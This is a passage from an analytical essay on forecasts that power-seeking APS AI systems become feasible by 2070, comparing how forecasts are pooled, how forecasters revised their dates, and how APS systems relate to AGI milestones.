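| The same, without the highest and lowest answers | 66% | 56% |

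The geometric mean of odds is the most sensitive to extreme estimates because 99 per cent and 99.99 per cent correspond to very different odds, 99 to 1 and 9,999 to 1. If the reviewer meant 99.99 per cent, this pooled estimate would rise to 76 per cent, while the median and the mean would barely change.

That sensitivity has a good justification. Suppose two forecasters give 10 and 90 per cent, and both learn something that doubles their odds. Their pooled odds should then double. The geometric mean of their odds does, from 1 to 2, but the mean of their probabilities rises only from 50 to 56 per cent, which raises the odds from 1 to 1.3. Jaime Sevilla, who has written in favour of the geometric mean, knew of two large empirical comparisons, and it outperformed the mean and the median in both.

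Sevilla made an exception for forecasts that rest on incompatible assumptions, where he would use the mean. A commenter on the Froolow essay gave an example. If a fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads 99 per cent or 1 per cent of the time, the chance of heads is the average, 50 per cent. The reviewers' disagreement is partly of this kind, because Wallace's view that APS systems require an understanding of AI goals and Kokotajlo's view that much larger neural networks would probably be enough cannot both be right. That favours the mean, 63 per cent, over 68 per cent, but the difference is too small to affect any decision.

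### Premises with extreme answers

The methods' results differ much more when someone gives a probability near zero. The table compares the timelines premise with Carlsmith's third premise, on the difficulty of building safe systems, and with the reviewers' totals. The middle row leaves out Soares, who answered a version with different conditions, and the anonymous reviewer who gave no number. The last row treats "over 77%" as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%.

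| Claim | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 70% | 63% | 68% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 58% | 50% | 38% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2070 | 2.8% | 17% | 1.3% |

Thorstad's 0.1 per cent is the main reason the geometric mean falls to 38 per cent on the third premise. His total of 0.00002 per cent has an even larger effect on the pooled total, which would be 3.4 per cent without him instead of 1.3. On the timelines premise, nobody's answer was low enough to pull the mean down that much, unless the ambiguous one was 0.99 per cent.

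The Froolow essay's 1.6 per cent, a geometric mean of odds over the 5,000 products, has the same problem. When probabilities are multiplied, one very low draw makes the product very low, and no high draw can make up for it because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Martin and colleagues showed that the drop depends largely on whether one uses the median or the mean. Two premises at 50 per cent each have a product of 25 per cent. If each premise is instead equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, the four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their median is 9 per cent, but their mean is still 25. In general, E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y), so if the estimates are independent, widening the uncertainty around the same means does not change the mean of the product. When Martin and colleagues widened the uncertainty around Carlsmith's own six numbers, the median risk fell from 5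 per cent to about 0.75 per cent and the mean hardly changed. They argued that the mean is the right figure for making decisions.

They also pointed out that the effect reverses if one rewrites the argument as a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. More uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival, so the world looks more dangerous. Because the method gives opposite answers depending on how the argument is worded, its results are a poor reason to become more or less worried.

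Mixing different people's answers causes a further error. One commenter imagined a person who gives 10 per cent to each of six premises and another who gives 99. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.0001 and 94 per cent, which average 47. If a computer instead picks the answer to each premise at random from one person or the other, the average product is under 3 per cent, because most of the draws combine answers from both people. In the survey, the effect was smaller but still large. The average risk was 17.3 per cent when each respondent's answers were kept together and 9.6 per cent when they were mixed across respondents.

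### How many separate opinions there are

Several of the pooled estimates include some of the same people. The interactive model and one of the Froolow checks both use the invited reviewers' estimates. Lifland is both a reviewer and a member of Samotsvety. A few Samotsvety members are superforecasters, so some may also have sat on Good Judgment's panel.

Nearly everyone had also read a report that contained the number 65. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, is hard to prove here. The superforecasters' answers show little sign of it, but there is some evidence for it among the others. The reader who gave 75 per cent attributed it to "my own subjective forecast of the trajectory of AI progress", which repeats Carlsmith's explanation of his own figure almost word for word. Carlsmith's figure may well have influenced that reader's estimate too.

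Shared errors quickly reduce the value of a large group. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, *n* forecasters are worth only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for these forecasts. If it were 0.3, the twelve reviewers would be worth about 2.8 independent forecasters, and adding more readers of the same report would never raise that above about 3.3.

Most of these people also came from one community, whose members read the same websites and talk to one another about AI. The five Samotsvety members from outside effective altruism put the chance of a takeover at 14 per cent, against 25 per cent for the whole group. Their forecasts of when AGI would arrive differed less from the group's, with a lower chance within 20 years and a higher one by 2100. Five people are too few to be sure, but the community seems to influence estimates of the later premises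 more than estimates of the first.

Forecasters who are more independent tend to know less about the argument. Lifland gave little weight to Metaculus because he guessed that fewer than 20 per cent of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Requiring that work selects people who have thought about the question, but also people who have seen the same arguments and the same estimate. A superforecaster who commented on Samotsvety's results praised the group's effort and noted that the group was less diverse than Metaculus or Good Judgment, but thought this mattered less than careful work by well-calibrated people.

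Lifland also put the chance of something like AGI by 2100 at 80 per cent. He said that to lower this to 70, he would need a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave reasonably consistent answers averaging about 25 per cent. On the log-odds scale, that gives the researchers slightly more than a fifth of the weight. Yagudin was more responsive to survey evidence. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, only 17 per cent agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve every important practical problem in their field this century. This surprised him and moved him somewhat towards later dates, because it conflicted with Kokotajlo's argument from computing power.

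## How the same forecasters have revised their dates

Few of Carlsmith and his reviewers have published a new estimate for the timelines premise, despite several years of rapid AI progress. Most of their later dates are for other milestones, such as AGI or an AI that could replace a company's programmers. Some revisions that appear to be about dates are actually about how dangerous AI would be.

### Carlsmith after 2021

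Carlsmith added three notes to his report in May 2022. In the abstract and introduction, he raised his estimate of the total risk from about 5 per cent to more than 10. At the start of his section on probabilities, he wrote that his estimates there "have shifted". He didn't change the six individual numbers, so the 65 per cent is still in the text, although the total it helped to produce is out of date.

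Even if Carlsmith had raised the probability of feasibility to 100 per cent, he could not have reached his new total without also changing the later premises. If he kept it at 65 per cent, the other five premises must now multiply to more than 15 per cent, about twice their earlier product.

He explained the change in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay about how people should revise their beliefs as AI improves. His original numbers implied that once APS systems were feasible, he would be about 92 per cent sure they would not cause an existential catastrophe. But when he imagined facing a machine that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He credited Kokotajlo with pointing out some of this to him years earlier.

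Carlsmith was therefore correcting his view of how dangerous the systems would be, and he gave no new evidence about when they would arrive. He realised "fairly quickly" after releasing the report that the total was too low. The revision could not have been a reaction to ChatGPT, which came out six months after the note.

The essay also shows how a forecaster can become more worried just because the technology looks nearer, using an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. Any waterfall has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of dying is 8 per cent at the start and rises to 10 per cent when you pass the first mile without seeing a sign, though you have learned nothing about the waterfall's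 size. Similarly, a person who becomes surer that APS systems are coming should become more worried, even if they think the systems are no more dangerous than before. This effect could raise Carlsmith's total by about half at most, but he had more than doubled it.

He did write that he had expected language models to improve fast, but that part of him was still surprised when he first used the latest ones. A few years earlier, he and a colleague had built a simple model of AI timelines with a stage called "wake-up", when the world realises what is happening and starts to take AI seriously. He thought that if they could have seen 2023 back then, they would have said it was the wake-up stage, though he added that there was a lot more waking up to do. This suggests that progress was at least as fast as he had expected, but we can't infer from it what he would now say about 2070.

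Elsewhere in 2023 he used a vaguer phrase instead of a percentage. He cut the report to less than half its length for the book *Essays on Longtermism*, and quoted the shortened version's conclusion in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He thought it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents would become possible and financially feasible within his lifetime. Riley Harris, who asked Carlsmith for feedback on a *Summary* of the chapter, used the same phrase but gave the date as 2070. The phrase is consistent with 65 per cent, but also with 55 or 95.

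Harris noted that Metaculus users had raised their probability of human-machine parity by 2040 from 54 per cent in 2021 to above 90 per cent in September 2023. Carlsmith had used Metaculus as one input among several for his original estimate, so the rise was a reason to go above 65 per cent. He doesn't appear to have published a figure that takes it into account.

At the end of October 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to join the AI company Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) he recalled that his old team had summed up its hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and he called this focus prescient. He also wrote that frontier models were starting to reach "increasingly superhuman levels of capability". Judging by these remarks, he probably expects APS systems well before 2070. He acknowledged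 that a company's culture and equity can distort its employees' views, which is a reason for caution about any new date he publishes.

### Aschenbrenner, from 25 per cent to AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner gave the timelines premise a 25 per cent probability in a review dated 10 August 2021. He later worked at OpenAI, and in June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

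He compared OpenAI's progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took four years, to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms added about as much again, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year. If both trends held, he expected another jump of similar size to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027. His combined rate is close to the 10.7-fold rate that Scott Alexander later cited against Cotra's forecast.

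Third, he argued that existing models were "hobbled" because they answered questions in a chat window and could not spend weeks on a problem, use a computer freely or check their own work. He expected developers to remove these limits and make chatbots more like remote colleagues. In 2021 he had treated long-range planning as a separate and difficult problem, but by 2024 he expected it to come largely from giving a capable model more time and better tools.

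An AI researcher of this kind would not necessarily be an APS system, because it could plan experiments for a month without modelling what would happen if it gained power over people. But Aschenbrenner also expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, and it is hard to imagine a superintelligence that could not understand power or make plans. His 25 per cent for 2070 therefore doesn't fit with what he wrote in 2024, and he would presumably have given a much higher number if asked again. We don't know how much higher, because the essays give no probability for APS systems.

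Carlsmith's 2023 essay offers a way to judge the size of such a change. A consistent forecaster should never give more than a 1 in *x* chance that a credence will later grow *x* times larger, because otherwise the average of the possible future credences would exceed the present one. If Aschenbrenner had moved from 25 to 90 per cent, he should have given this at most a 28 per cent chance (25/90) in 2021. The shift would have been somewhat surprising given his earlier view, but it wouldn't show that he had reasoned badly. Wallace, who started at 10 per cent, should have given at most an 11 per cent chance to ever reaching 90.

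Carlsmith also warned people against resisting a change to their estimates just because it would make their earlier numbers look bad. He thought it was better to say "oops".

### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Kokotajlo has published more about his dates than any other reviewer. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the publication date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he helped write the sequel, *AI 2027*. Still, specific predictions that hold up for four years are some reason to take a forecaster seriously.

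OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after that post. He left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small research group, to write the sequel. Lifland, who had given the same 65 per cent as Carlsmith, joined him. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and have superintelligent systems by the end of the year.

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as the group's best guess. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the aim was a story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A detailed story is less likely than a vague one, but he thought working through a specific case was still useful. He said the scenario's pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028.

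The group then built a quantitative forecast, the AI Futures Model, and in early 2026 it gave later dates. Kokotajlo's median for what the group calls an automated coder was late 2029. In the scenario, AI systems had outperformed the best human programmers by early 2027, so his date for a roughly comparable milestone was now more than two years later.

Some news articles presented the model as a change of mind, and in January 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead wrote a post to correct what they saw as misunderstandings. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the post showed that their medians had shifted gradually over the years. To reduce confusion, the group also changed the default settings of its public model from Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo expects advanced AI sooner than Lifland does, so part of the apparent delay between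 the scenario's dates and the model's earlier default results came from their disagreement.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the model, moved the forecasters' dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030, which implies it was around the end of 2031 before.

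| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (Kokotajlo), 2022 (Lifland) | APS systems | Median 2030; 77% by 2070 | 65% by 2070 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | About the end of 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

The first reason they listed in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* was that they had switched to version 1.1 of the time-horizon measurements from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

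A change in the doubling rate can shift a forecast by a couple of years, even if the definition of an automated coder stays the same. METR's January table gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. Suppose that an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. That is 375 times longer, or between eight and nine doublings, which would take about 4.6 years at the slower rate and 2.1 years at the faster one. The 2,000 hours is an invented figure, and a different one would move both dates.

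In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier and that better methods and evidence had made it somewhat more confident. Its original model had used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (a combination of hardware quantity and algorithm quality) an automated coder would require. The horizons had become a weak basis for that estimate because METR had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the best models had reached that level.

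### How an automated coder differs from an APS system

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as AI that a leading AI company would rather keep using for software engineering than keep all its human software engineers. This depends on the AI's overall usefulness, including its speed and how many copies the company can run, so the AI could meet the definition while the best human engineers were still better at some parts of the job. Carlsmith's threshold instead compares AI with the best humans.

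An AI system that could replace a whole engineering department would probably be close to Carlsmith's threshold for advanced capability, because engineering is one of his examples. It would also have to plan, since large software projects take months and involve many dependent steps. Strategic awareness is the most doubtful of the three properties. A program could maintain a company's code very well without using any model of what it would gain by controlling the company.

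An APS system could also come before the automated coder. A system that beat every human at hacking and planned with an accurate picture of its own situation would count as APS, even if companies still needed people to write most of their software. A forecast date for the automated coder is therefore evidence about when APS systems will become feasible, but it can't simply replace a forecast date for them.

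### The effect of time passing

Kokotajlo's median for APS systems in 2021 was 2030, and his median for an automated coder in April 2026 was mid-2028. The two dates are close, and keeping a forecast near the same year as that year approaches means becoming more confident in it.

Suppose that in 2021 he spread his 50 per cent evenly over the nine years to 2030, and the next 27 points evenly over the forty years to 2070. If nobody had built an APS system by spring 2026, he would have had to drop the roughly 26 points he had given to the years already past, leaving 74. His new median would be the year by which half of those, 37 points, had accumulated. Only 24 lie between 2026 and 2030, and the other 13 take until about 2049. With no other evidence, he should have moved his median almost twenty years later.

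He kept an early date, so he must have taken the progress of those years as strong evidence that the remaining steps were short. This is only a rough comparison, because the two medians are for different milestones and he may never have spread his probability so evenly. But it means that people who in 2021 expected AI to arrive early, and still do, have updated in a way their dates don't show, which is a reason to ask them what evidence justified the update. In Kokotajlo's case, the answer given in April was largely about METR's measurements, which come from software tasks and provide little evidence about strategy or persuasion.

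He and Lifland have moved their dates in both directions, which is a good sign. The April post opened with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Forecasters whose dates always move the same way have probably been too slow to learn, because they could have predicted the next move and made it in advance. Moving a date two years later and then one and a half years earlier is more like what we'd expect from people responding to mixed evidence, though it also shows that the exact year isn't very reliable.

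### Soares, Thorstad and the others

Soares, who gave the timelines premise a probability of 85 per cent in 2021, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they emphasise how often fast progress has surprised forecasters. Metaculus users moved their date for general AI from 2049 to 2033 within two years, and superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it then did.

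This supports Soares's 2021 argument that other people's dates were too late, but it doesn't give a new date of his own. "This worrisome sort of AI" is also closer to his old idea of AI "worth worrying about" than to Carlsmith's definition. His number also had little room to rise. If he raised his 85 per cent to 95 and kept his other two premises at 95, his probability of catastrophe by 2070 would go from 77 to about 86 per cent.

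Thorstad has revised his view of the danger downwards. Carlsmith reported in his 2023 essay that Thorstad had come to think his own estimate of 0.00002 per cent "too generous", and also doubted that estimating AI risk made good methodological sense. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raised five challenges to mathematical results that supposedly show artificial agents are likely to seek power. All of this concerns the later premises, not feasibility, to which Thorstad had given 75 per cent. Neither his lower total nor Carlsmith's higher one is evidence that they now expect APS systems at a different date.

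Garfinkel, Nanda and Wallace don't seem to have published new estimates of the premise. The people who keep publishing dates are mostly those who think the subject is urgent. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast AI for a living, and Aschenbrenner wrote his essays to warn that almost nobody was prepared. A reviewer who still thought APS systems were unlikely this century would have had much less reason to write a post about it, so the public revisions probably overstate how far the whole group has moved.

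### What an earlier median implies about 2070

Suppose a forecaster has a median of mid-2030 for an automated coder, as Lifland did in April 2026. That gives a 50 per cent chance that one exists by then, and leaves two questions about APS systems. How likely are they by 2070 if the automated coder arrives by mid-2030, and how likely are they if it does not? The probability for the timelines premise is the average of the two answers. The figures below are invented to show the range:

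| APS systems by 2070 if the coder arrives by mid-2030 | APS systems by 2070 if it does not | Timelines premise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% |

Lifland could keep his 65 per cent for 2070, but only by accepting one of two unusual views. He might think that if automated coding doesn't come soon, APS systems will probably take more than forty years. Or he might think that companies could have automated coders for forty years and still have a good chance of failing to build anything with strategic awareness. The second view is hard to believe, partly because the automated coders would themselves be working on AI. A number well above 65 per cent seems more natural for him, though he may disagree.

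The first view is more plausible. Kokotajlo's 2021 numbers implied something like it, probably because spending on compute cannot keep growing so quickly. A reader of Carlsmith's 2023 essay described an earlier version of this argument. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so some people concluded that AGI would arrive before then or progress would stall. Compute was actually doubling every six to ten months, which let the trend last longer, and developers were getting more out of it than the early research had suggested.

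The same could happen again with the trends behind the current forecasts. If the growth in time horizons or spending runs out before an automated coder arrives, the forecasters who relied on it would have to move their medians later, perhaps by decades, and lower their probabilities for 2070. If it doesn't run out, the remaining uncertainty about the timelines premise will mostly concern its wording, namely whether the systems people can build by then really plan with an understanding of power, and who decides that they do.

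## Whether APS systems should arrive before AGI

Most forecasters give dates for AGI, so readers who use those dates to judge the timelines premise need to know whether AGI or APS systems are easier to reach. Part of the answer follows from the definitions alone.

### What the definitions imply

APS systems need less breadth than high-level machine intelligence, because they have to excel at only some set of powerful tasks, while high-level machine intelligence covers every task. The timelines premise is also easier to satisfy than a forecast that AGI will exist by some year, because it requires only that people could build APS systems, not that anyone does.

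The APS threshold is higher in one respect, because the definition of high-level machine intelligence includes neither planning nor strategic awareness. Carlsmith gave several reasons why an automated economy might do without them. Translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond don't seem to need strategic planning. Specialisation is often useful, and a system with one narrow job has less need to understand the wider world. Companies might also avoid systems that plan and understand their situation, because such systems are risky or might deserve moral concern.

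These are mostly reasons to doubt that people will build APS systems, and much weaker reasons to doubt that they could. Suppose that separate programs, none of which plans, do all the world's research, engineering, hacking and political strategy better than humans. APS systems would then be infeasible only if nobody could add a planner to those programs, even with the help of machines that outdo every human AI researcher. That is hard to believe, so if high-level machine intelligence exists, APS systems are almost certainly feasible. The reverse doesn't hold, because a superhuman hacking system that understands power could be feasible while people still do most of the world's work.

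Transformative AI is less closely tied to APS systems. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which compares forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with other estimates, notes that high-level machine intelligence has to outperform people at all tasks, whereas transformative AI could complement them at some. Tools that leave the planning to people could transform an economy, and the argument about adding a planner is weaker for such tools because they might not be superhuman at anything that brings power. Carlsmith also pointed out that a system can far outperform the best individual workers and still lose to the best human organisations with the best technology, so some APS systems might change very little.

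| If this is true | Are APS systems feasible? | Does the feasibility of APS systems guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has built an APS system | Yes | No, people may choose not to build one |
| High-level machine intelligence exists | Almost certainly | No, one powerful skill is enough for an APS system |
| AI has transformed the economy | Probably, but tools that complement people might suffice | No, an APS system may be narrow, unbuilt or outmatched |

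AGI is missing from the table because its place in the order depends on how it is defined. If the definition is close to high-level machine intelligence, APS systems should become feasible before AGI or at about the same time. Under other definitions, AGI can come first.

### A reader who thought APS systems were harder

One reader who summarized Carlsmith's report called APS systems "much more advanced" than the AGI that Metaculus users were forecasting. The reader was therefore not surprised that Carlsmith was less confident that APS systems would arrive in a similar period. Metaculus has two questions about AGI, and the reader's comparison fits one of them much better.

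The reader listed a two-hour Turing test, two tests with a 90 per cent pass mark and general robotic abilities, and gave the Metaculus users' date as 2032. That matches the harder Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, whose median has stood at November 2031. The median for the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, has stood at December 2026, which is much too early to be the reader's figure.

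The prediction market site Manifold runs a copy of the harder question. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single unified system has to do all of the following:

- convince judges who are trying to expose it that it is human, in a two-hour conversation that can include images and audio;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
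- score at least 75 per cent in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90 per cent on average;
- solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

None of this requires an AI to beat the best humans at anything, and it doesn't clearly require planning. To get through two hours of hostile questions, a system would need to say sensible things about what would happen if it resisted being turned off, but it wouldn't need to use that knowledge to form its own plans. The reader was right that Carlsmith set a higher level of skill.

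However, the reader also took him to mean that APS systems outperform the best humans "in a range of tasks", while the definition says only "some set". A superhuman hacking system that can't hold a conversation or build a model car could be an APS system but would fail the Metaculus test. An APS system could also be a collection of cooperating programs, which the Metaculus question excludes by requiring a "unified" system. Neither milestone implies the other, so the Metaculus date isn't an upper or lower limit on when APS systems will arrive. Which comes first depends on whether versatile robots are harder to build than a system with superhuman performance in one important field.

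As evidence for his 65 per cent estimate, Carlsmith cited a median forecast of 2038 for the date when the first AGI is "publicly known". The easier of the two Metaculus questions seems to have had almost that wording before it was changed to ask about "weakly general" AI, so 2038 was probably a forecast of the easier milestone. If so, it is weaker evidence for a high probability of APS systems than it appears.

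### The panel's 80 per cent and 40 per cent

The Good Judgment panel of superforecasters gave probabilities for both APS systems and AGI, so it is the best available test of how far apart forecasters place the two milestones. The panel's final median probability that it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build APS systems by 2070 was 80 per cent. Its median probabilities that AGI would "exist" by the first day of 2043, 2070 and 2100 were 12, 40 and 60 per cent.

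If one person held both views about 2070, they would have to give a lot of probability to futures with feasible APS systems and no AGI. The minimum is

P(APS feasible and no AGI) ≥ P(APS feasible) − P(AGI exists) = 80 − 40 = 40 points.

The minimum applies when APS systems are feasible in every future that contains AGI:

| By 2070 | AGI exists | No AGI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 40 | 40 | 80 |
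| APS systems not feasible | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

AGI does not exist in at least half of the futures where people can build APS systems by 2070. If APS systems were not feasible in a tenth of the futures with AGI, the probability of feasible APS systems without AGI would rise from 40 to 44 per cent, or 55 per cent of the futures with feasible APS systems.

The panel's median probability of AGI by 2100 is 60 per cent, 20 points lower than its figure for feasible APS systems by 2070. Together, these figures imply that in at least a quarter of the futures where APS systems are feasible by 2070, there would still be no AGI by 2100. Between 2043 and 2100 the AGI medians imply a fairly steady chance of about 1.4 per cent a year. If that rate continued, the probability of AGI would reach 80 per cent in about 2150, eighty years later than the panel's forecast for feasible APS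 systems.

However, a panel median is not one person's opinion, and differences between medians can mislead. Here are three invented forecasters, each of them perfectly consistent:

| Forecaster | APS feasible by 2070 | AGI exists by 2070 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| B | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Median | 80% | 40% | 10 points |

The median forecasts for APS systems and AGI can be 40 percentage points apart even when the typical forecaster sees a gap of only 10. Good Judgment's public spreadsheet has no individual answers to the AGI questions, so readers can't check whether this happened. The first-round answers on APS systems split into two groups, with nobody between 35 and 60 per cent. With a split like that, a few people who treat the two milestones differently can move the median a long way.

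The panel's other medians don't fit together exactly either. Its medians for the six premises of Carlsmith's argument multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but its median for the total risk was 1 per cent. We can be more confident in the order of the milestones than in the size of the gap between them. If the same people answered both questions and each gave AGI no more probability than APS systems, the median for AGI could not be higher than the median for APS systems.

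### Which AGI the panel had in mind

The spreadsheet doesn't define AGI. The panel probably used the FTX Future Fund's definition, because the fund started the project and had published very similar questions. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, then at the fund, announced a prize competition for analysis that would change the fund's mind about AI. He gave his own probabilities for AGI by 2043 and by 2100, and for humanity going extinct or losing most of its potential through "loss of control of AGI", if AGI arrived by 2070. Good Judgment's extra questions use the same years and nearly the same phrases. Good Judgment was also going to choose superforecasters to judge some of the competition entries.

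The fund's definition, which Samotsvety's AGI questions also used, compares AI's effects with those of cheap, complete substitutes for human labour. Beckstead imagined a world where one or more programs could between them do every human job for 25 dollars an hour or less, and where some companies had only AI managers and workers. He counted AGI as developed if AI systems "power a comparably profound transformation", economic or otherwise.

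Beckstead's test is demanding in one way, because it requires AGI to have changed the world about as much as complete automation would. A company that built a superhuman strategist and kept it on a few servers would satisfy the timelines premise but not this test.

In other ways the test is looser than complete automation. People could still do some jobs, such as those that provide emotional support. Beckstead thought that PASTA, Holden Karnofsky's name for AI that automates scientific and technological progress, would probably count. Human extinction caused by AI would count automatically, as would a drastic limit on humanity's potential. If the panel used this definition, any existential catastrophe from APS systems by 2070 would count as AGI. The catastrophes that Carlsmith was worried about could then not occur by that year in a future with feasible APS systems but no AGI.

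Open Philanthropy, which later took over the project, used a different definition of AGI in its own *AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). There, AGI meant something like AI that developers can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. This is much closer to Carlsmith's premise because it concerns what developers could do. The panel's questions fit Beckstead's version better, since they use the word "exist" and include 2100.

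### Where the forty points could come from

Some of the gap must exist because a system can be feasible without being built. The superforecasters gave a 90 per cent chance of strong incentives to build APS systems if they were feasible, so weak incentives account for about 8 of the 80 percentage points. That leaves a 72 per cent chance that APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, compared with 40 per cent for AGI.

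Delay could explain more of the gap, but not all of it. APS systems might become feasible in the 2060s, too late to transform the economy by 2070. But suppose the panel's 80 points were spread evenly over the 47 years from 2023 to 2070, and AGI always followed feasible APS systems after a fixed interval. The interval would have to be about 23 years to bring the AGI figure for 2070 down to 40 per cent. AGI would then have no chance of arriving by 2043 and at least an 80 per cent chance by 2100, but the panel gave it 12 per cent and 60 per cent. The panel must have thought there were many futures in which APS systems would be feasible for a very long time without AI ever transforming the economy that deeply.

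The most obvious reason to expect APS systems before AGI is that they need a narrower range of abilities. AI might surpass every human at hacking or persuasion decades before it can run hospitals and building sites. But Beckstead's definition of AGI doesn't require AI to do every job. Carlsmith's list of powerful skills includes research and engineering, and a system that fully automated both would be close to PASTA, which probably counts as AGI once it has had its effect. Breadth therefore explains the gap best for forecasters who expect the first APS systems to specialize in something other than science, or who think physical experiments, regulation and slow-moving companies would hold back even a superhuman scientist.

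The wording of the questions may affect forecasts as much as forecasters' views about AI do. According to the newsletter *Futures of Intelligence*, researchers in a large 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines doing all tasks and 2116 for automating all occupations. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. If this difference in wording can move a date by about seventy years, then changing "possible and financially feasible" to "exist" could move a probability by much more than the real difference justifies. Nobody had specified a price or a test for feasibility, so a generous forecaster could give that premise a high probability without expecting much to change.

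A mixture of these explanations seems most likely, and the wording probably accounts for much of the gap. The definitions justify a higher probability for APS systems, but they don't obviously justify assuming that at least a quarter of the futures with APS systems would go another thirty years without AGI. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes a similar caution from Carlsmith, who wrote in a footnote that the two forecasts are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but that whether the differences "warrant this large of a gap" was "a further question".

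A reader who thinks the gap is too wide can close it by raising the panel's probability of AGI or by lowering its probability of APS systems. The medians don't show which number is wrong. Both the 80 per cent for APS systems and the 40 per cent for AGI come from superforecasters, so their source is no reason to trust one over the other.

### The same test for Carlsmith's 65 per cent

Carlsmith gave APS systems a probability of 65 per cent, while the figure he cited from Cotra for transformative AI by the same year was over 65 per cent. One might expect the opposite, because he deliberately included weaker systems in his definition.

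The difference between feasible and existing can't explain why Carlsmith's 65 per cent is lower than Cotra's figure, because hers is also about feasibility. According to the XPT comparison, her curve overstates the probability of transformative AI itself in 2030, roughly matches it in 2050 and understates it in 2100. Since 2070 lies between the last two dates, correcting for this would probably raise her figure a little and widen the gap.

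Carlsmith never said that he shared Cotra's forecast for transformative AI. Her forecast is consistent with his 65 per cent for APS systems if they are feasible in 90 per cent of futures with transformative AI and 20 per cent of futures without it. If they are feasible in half of the futures without it, his 65 per cent implies only a 38 per cent chance of transformative AI. So Carlsmith could accept her forecast only if he thought that APS systems would rarely become feasible without transforming the world.

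The panel's medians imply the opposite. If AGI does not arrive by 2070, they put the chance that APS systems are feasible by then at 67 per cent or more (at least 40 of the remaining 60 points). That is higher than Carlsmith's 65 per cent for all futures together. The panel's own figure for all futures was 80 per cent, yet at 40 per cent for AGI it was much less confident than Cotra that AI would transform the world by 2070. Much of the gap between Carlsmith and the panel may therefore reflect different views of what an APS system has to be able to do, and little disagreement about how fast AI would improve.

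## APS dates beside AGI and transformative AI dates

Few forecasters besides the Good Judgment panel have given numbers for both APS systems and AGI. Some gave the probability of reaching a milestone by a fixed year, and others gave the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of being reached. The two tables below compare the main forecasts, and the last column of each shows whether the question was about what people could build or what would exist.

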